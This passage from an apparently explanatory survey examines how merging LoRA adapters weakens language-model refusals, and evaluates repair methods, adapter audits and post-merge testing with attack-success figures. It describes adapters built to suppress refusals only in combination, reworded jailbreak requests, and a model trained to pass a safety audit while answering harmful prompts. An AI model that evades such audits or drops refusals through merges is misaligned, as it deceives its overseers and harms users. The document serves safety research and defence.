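The comparison is reliable only if the original model can be trusted. If the uploader can choose the original, she can pick a model that is already uncensored, and the comparison will show little change. Hurtado therefore recommends that its publisher sign the original so that the platform can verify which file it is using.

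### Checking that an adapter fits

A partner adapter can also spoil a merge because it was trained for a different base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes checking that the base model declared in the adapter's file is exactly the one in the merge, and that the weight change BA is large enough to have an effect.

The sample consisted of 80 adapters from Hugging Face, 40 chosen at random from the search results for each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Of these, 62 loaded and only six passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 66% listed a different base model and 18% made almost no change to the weights.

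Many of the mismatched adapters work well on the model they declare, often an earlier version of Mistral, so these figures don't mean that most public adapters are defective. The sample shows what someone is likely to get by searching for a model's name without checking the version.

Merging an adapter trained for a different version of the model can greatly reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1 solved 61.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after a full-strength merge with four suitable adapters. Adding a fifth adapter, trained for Llama 3, reduced this to 38.1%, while adding a nearly empty adapter instead left it at 61.2%. On ten short prompts, the mismatched adapter changed the model's next-word predictions no more than a normal adapter might, so checking an adapter's declared base model version is more reliable than a quick trial.

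Aharon and colleagues measured skills rather than refusals, and they warn that a harmful adapter can pass both checks. But the audit would also improve research on safety edits. If researchers add a nearly empty partner adapter at full strength, any edit will survive and look more robust than it is. A mismatched partner adapter could make the edit look less robust than it is by damaging the whole model.

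### Removing the unsafe part of a partner

SubSafe-Merge, Ma and colleagues' repair method, removes the part of the partner that lies in the safety subspace. For each matrix, it replaces the partner's change τ with

τ − UUᵀτ

and then merges what remains in the usual way. In the terms used earlier, this removes opposition along the known safety directions but leaves any bypass in place. The table shows attack success rates with the partner at a coefficient of 0.6.

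| Chat model | How the partner lost its refusals | Before merging | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Same recipe, overlap 0.99 | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama | Same recipe, overlap 0.99 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral | Same recipe, overlap 0.99 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen | Different recipe, overlap 0.32 | 19.5% | 62% | 42% |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning, overlap 0.001 | 19.5% | 47% | 45% |

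The repair worked fully for the same recipe, partly for a related one and hardly at all for the fine-tuned partner. Qwen's mathematics score in the first row was 80% with or without the repair.

That unchanged score is weak evidence that the method preserves useful skills. An overlap of 0.99 means that the projection deletes almost the entire partner, so the repaired merge is nearly the original chat model. The partner also had no new skill to lose. A specialist model that has gained a skill, such as medical knowledge, and lost its refusals is a harder case. The medical knowledge should survive the projection, since ordinary skills barely overlap with the safety subspace. The refusals would come back only if the specialist had lost them along the directions that the method removes.

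A website that edits image adapters could try the same approach with better information. It has each adapter from before and after the edit, so it can calculate the edit E exactly and look for merge partners that would counteract it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the method would still miss a bypass.

### Replacing layers that have drifted

*SafeMERGE* addresses a different accident, in which a developer fine-tunes a chat model on a harmless task and it loses some of its refusals. The repair uses a second adapter, trained on up to 2,500 examples of safe behaviour, and decides layer by layer where to use it. Let V be the difference between the aligned model's weights and its pretrained base's in one layer, and let C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. If the task adapter changes that layer by ΔW, its score is the cosine similarity

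ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

The method blends a layer with the safe adapter's version only when the layer's score is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. About 30 layers in each model needed blending.

These results are for models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The harm columns show how often a classifier judged the models' replies to harmful requests unsafe.

| Model | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, repaired | Harm, original | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, repaired |
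|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.1% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |

Three of the four repaired models were safer than the originals, presumably because the second adapter adds more safety training. Gudipudi and colleagues found that a safety adapter can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a developer should test for that too.

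The method would be a poor filter for uncensored partners because it gives a change that undoes the safety training the same score as one that reinforces it. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, so the cosine between them stays the same. This contradicts the paper's claim that a low score means a layer's change is either at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it.

Ma and colleagues' overlap score doesn't distinguish these two cases either, but they treat a high score as the warning sign. When they compared SubSafe-Merge with SafeMERGE, their version of SafeMERGE deleted the partner's changes in layers with high overlap, whereas the published method blends layers with low similarity. Their version reduced Qwen's attack success rate to 16.5%, close to the 18.2% for SubSafe-Merge. This is useful evidence about deleting a partner's changes in selected layers, but it doesn't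 test the published method.

### Keeping skills and safety in separate weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, start from the idea that merging damages safety because different abilities compete for the same weights. For each ability, they take example questions and answers and multiply every weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the weight matters. They do this in both the pretrained base and the fine-tuned model, and keep a change only where the weight ranks highly in both. If two models claim the same weight, the method uses neither change and the weight keeps its base value. (As printed, the formula for this last step would do nothing in a merge of two models, but the results show a large effect there.)

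With Mistral, the gain in safety cost nearly all of the new skill.

| Mistral model | Attack success rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics model | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Plain sum of the two | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| LED-Merging, contested weights not removed | 63.0% | 72.9% |

The merged model was much safer than either original but no better at mathematics than the chat model, so the merge did not achieve its purpose. Keeping the contested weights restored most of the mathematical ability but made the model less safe.

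The method did better when Ma, Liu and colleagues merged the chat version of Llama-3 8B with a programming model. The merged model complied with 14.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 21.5% for the chat model and 61.3% for the programming model. It also solved 47.2% of one set of programming tasks, while the programming model solved 33.6%.

Adding a mathematics model as a third part of the merge raised the attack success rate to 20.8%. This merge solved 52.4% of the school mathematics problems, while the chat model alone solved 81.1%. The paper's abstract cites the 52.4% as an example of preserving 95% of utility, but it is only 66% of the mathematics model's score.

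### Merging a model with its earlier self

The simplest repair is to average a fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. This only scales down the change from fine-tuning, so someone who still has that change as an adapter can get the same result by lowering the adapter's strength.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* reports tests on three chat models and four tasks. The largest improvement was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on conversations between doctors and patients. Fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate from 0% to 30.1%, and averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning lowered it to 0.3%. The model's answers were also slightly closer to the reference answers than before the repair. Two more elaborate merging methods, DARE and SLERP, left the rate at 5.6% and 5.8%.

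Averaging helped less in other cases. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its rate on a second set of harmful requests from 9.1% to 17.9%, and averaging reduced it only to 12.3%. When the same model was fine-tuned to use software tools, averaging raised the rate on that set from 8.1% to 9.4%.

The experiments used only harmless training data and direct requests, with no attempts to talk the model out of refusing. Lowering a partner's weight in the merge is less effective when the partner was built to remove refusals. In Ma and colleagues' merges, such a partner made Qwen less safe even at a coefficient of 0.2.

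### Testing the merged model

Testing each adapter separately can't show that a merge is safe, because summing adapters can compound small harmful effects and averaging them can dilute a safety edit. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using adapters designed to suppress refusals only when combined.

A platform with many adapters would not have time to test every combination. With n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 100 adapters give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even if each is tested at only one merge ratio. Trying five coefficients for each adapter raises the number of tests to 123,750 for pairs and about 20.2 million for triples. The 958 usable public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct mentioned earlier would give 458,403 pairs and about 146 million triples at one ratio each.

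More thorough tests take longer. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor to attack a merged model with 50 requests, using a program that searches for text to add to each request. At that speed, one processor would need 1.7 years to test the 4,950 pairs at one ratio each, and 55 years to test the triples. A platform could still test popular combinations and those that seem most dangerous.

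The person merging has much less testing to do because she needs to test only the model she plans to use. She should compare it with the original model on harmful requests, harmless requests and the skill she wanted from the merge.

Testing a merged model only on fixed requests can miss a serious weakness. Ma and colleagues also reworded each request in six well-known ways that can get around refusals. After a merge with a mathematics adapter at 0.6, Qwen's attack success rate was 10% on the original requests and 70% on the reworded ones. Gemma-2-9B's was 2% and 60%, while Phi-4-mini's was 14% on both.

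Most of this weakness was present before the merge. Reworded requests succeeded 76% of the time on the unmerged Qwen and 64% on the unmerged Gemma. Someone who tested only the merged model might therefore reject a harmless partner adapter for a weakness the model already had. Repairing the merge doesn't remove that weakness. SubSafe-Merge returned Qwen to its original level on ordinary requests, but reworded ones still succeeded 76% of the time.

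If a merged model fails, its maker should go back to the separate files and remove the other adapters one at a time to find the cause. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which introduces a way to combine several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a behaviour to its source. Someone who downloads only the merged model may be unable to tell which part caused the problem.

Someone who wants harmful output can ignore the overlap score, merge without a repair and keep whichever model fails the safety test. A platform can require an audit before it accepts an upload, but a determined owner can evade it. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model to evade the two-part audit, and it passed while giving unsafe replies to all 20 harmful prompts in the final test.
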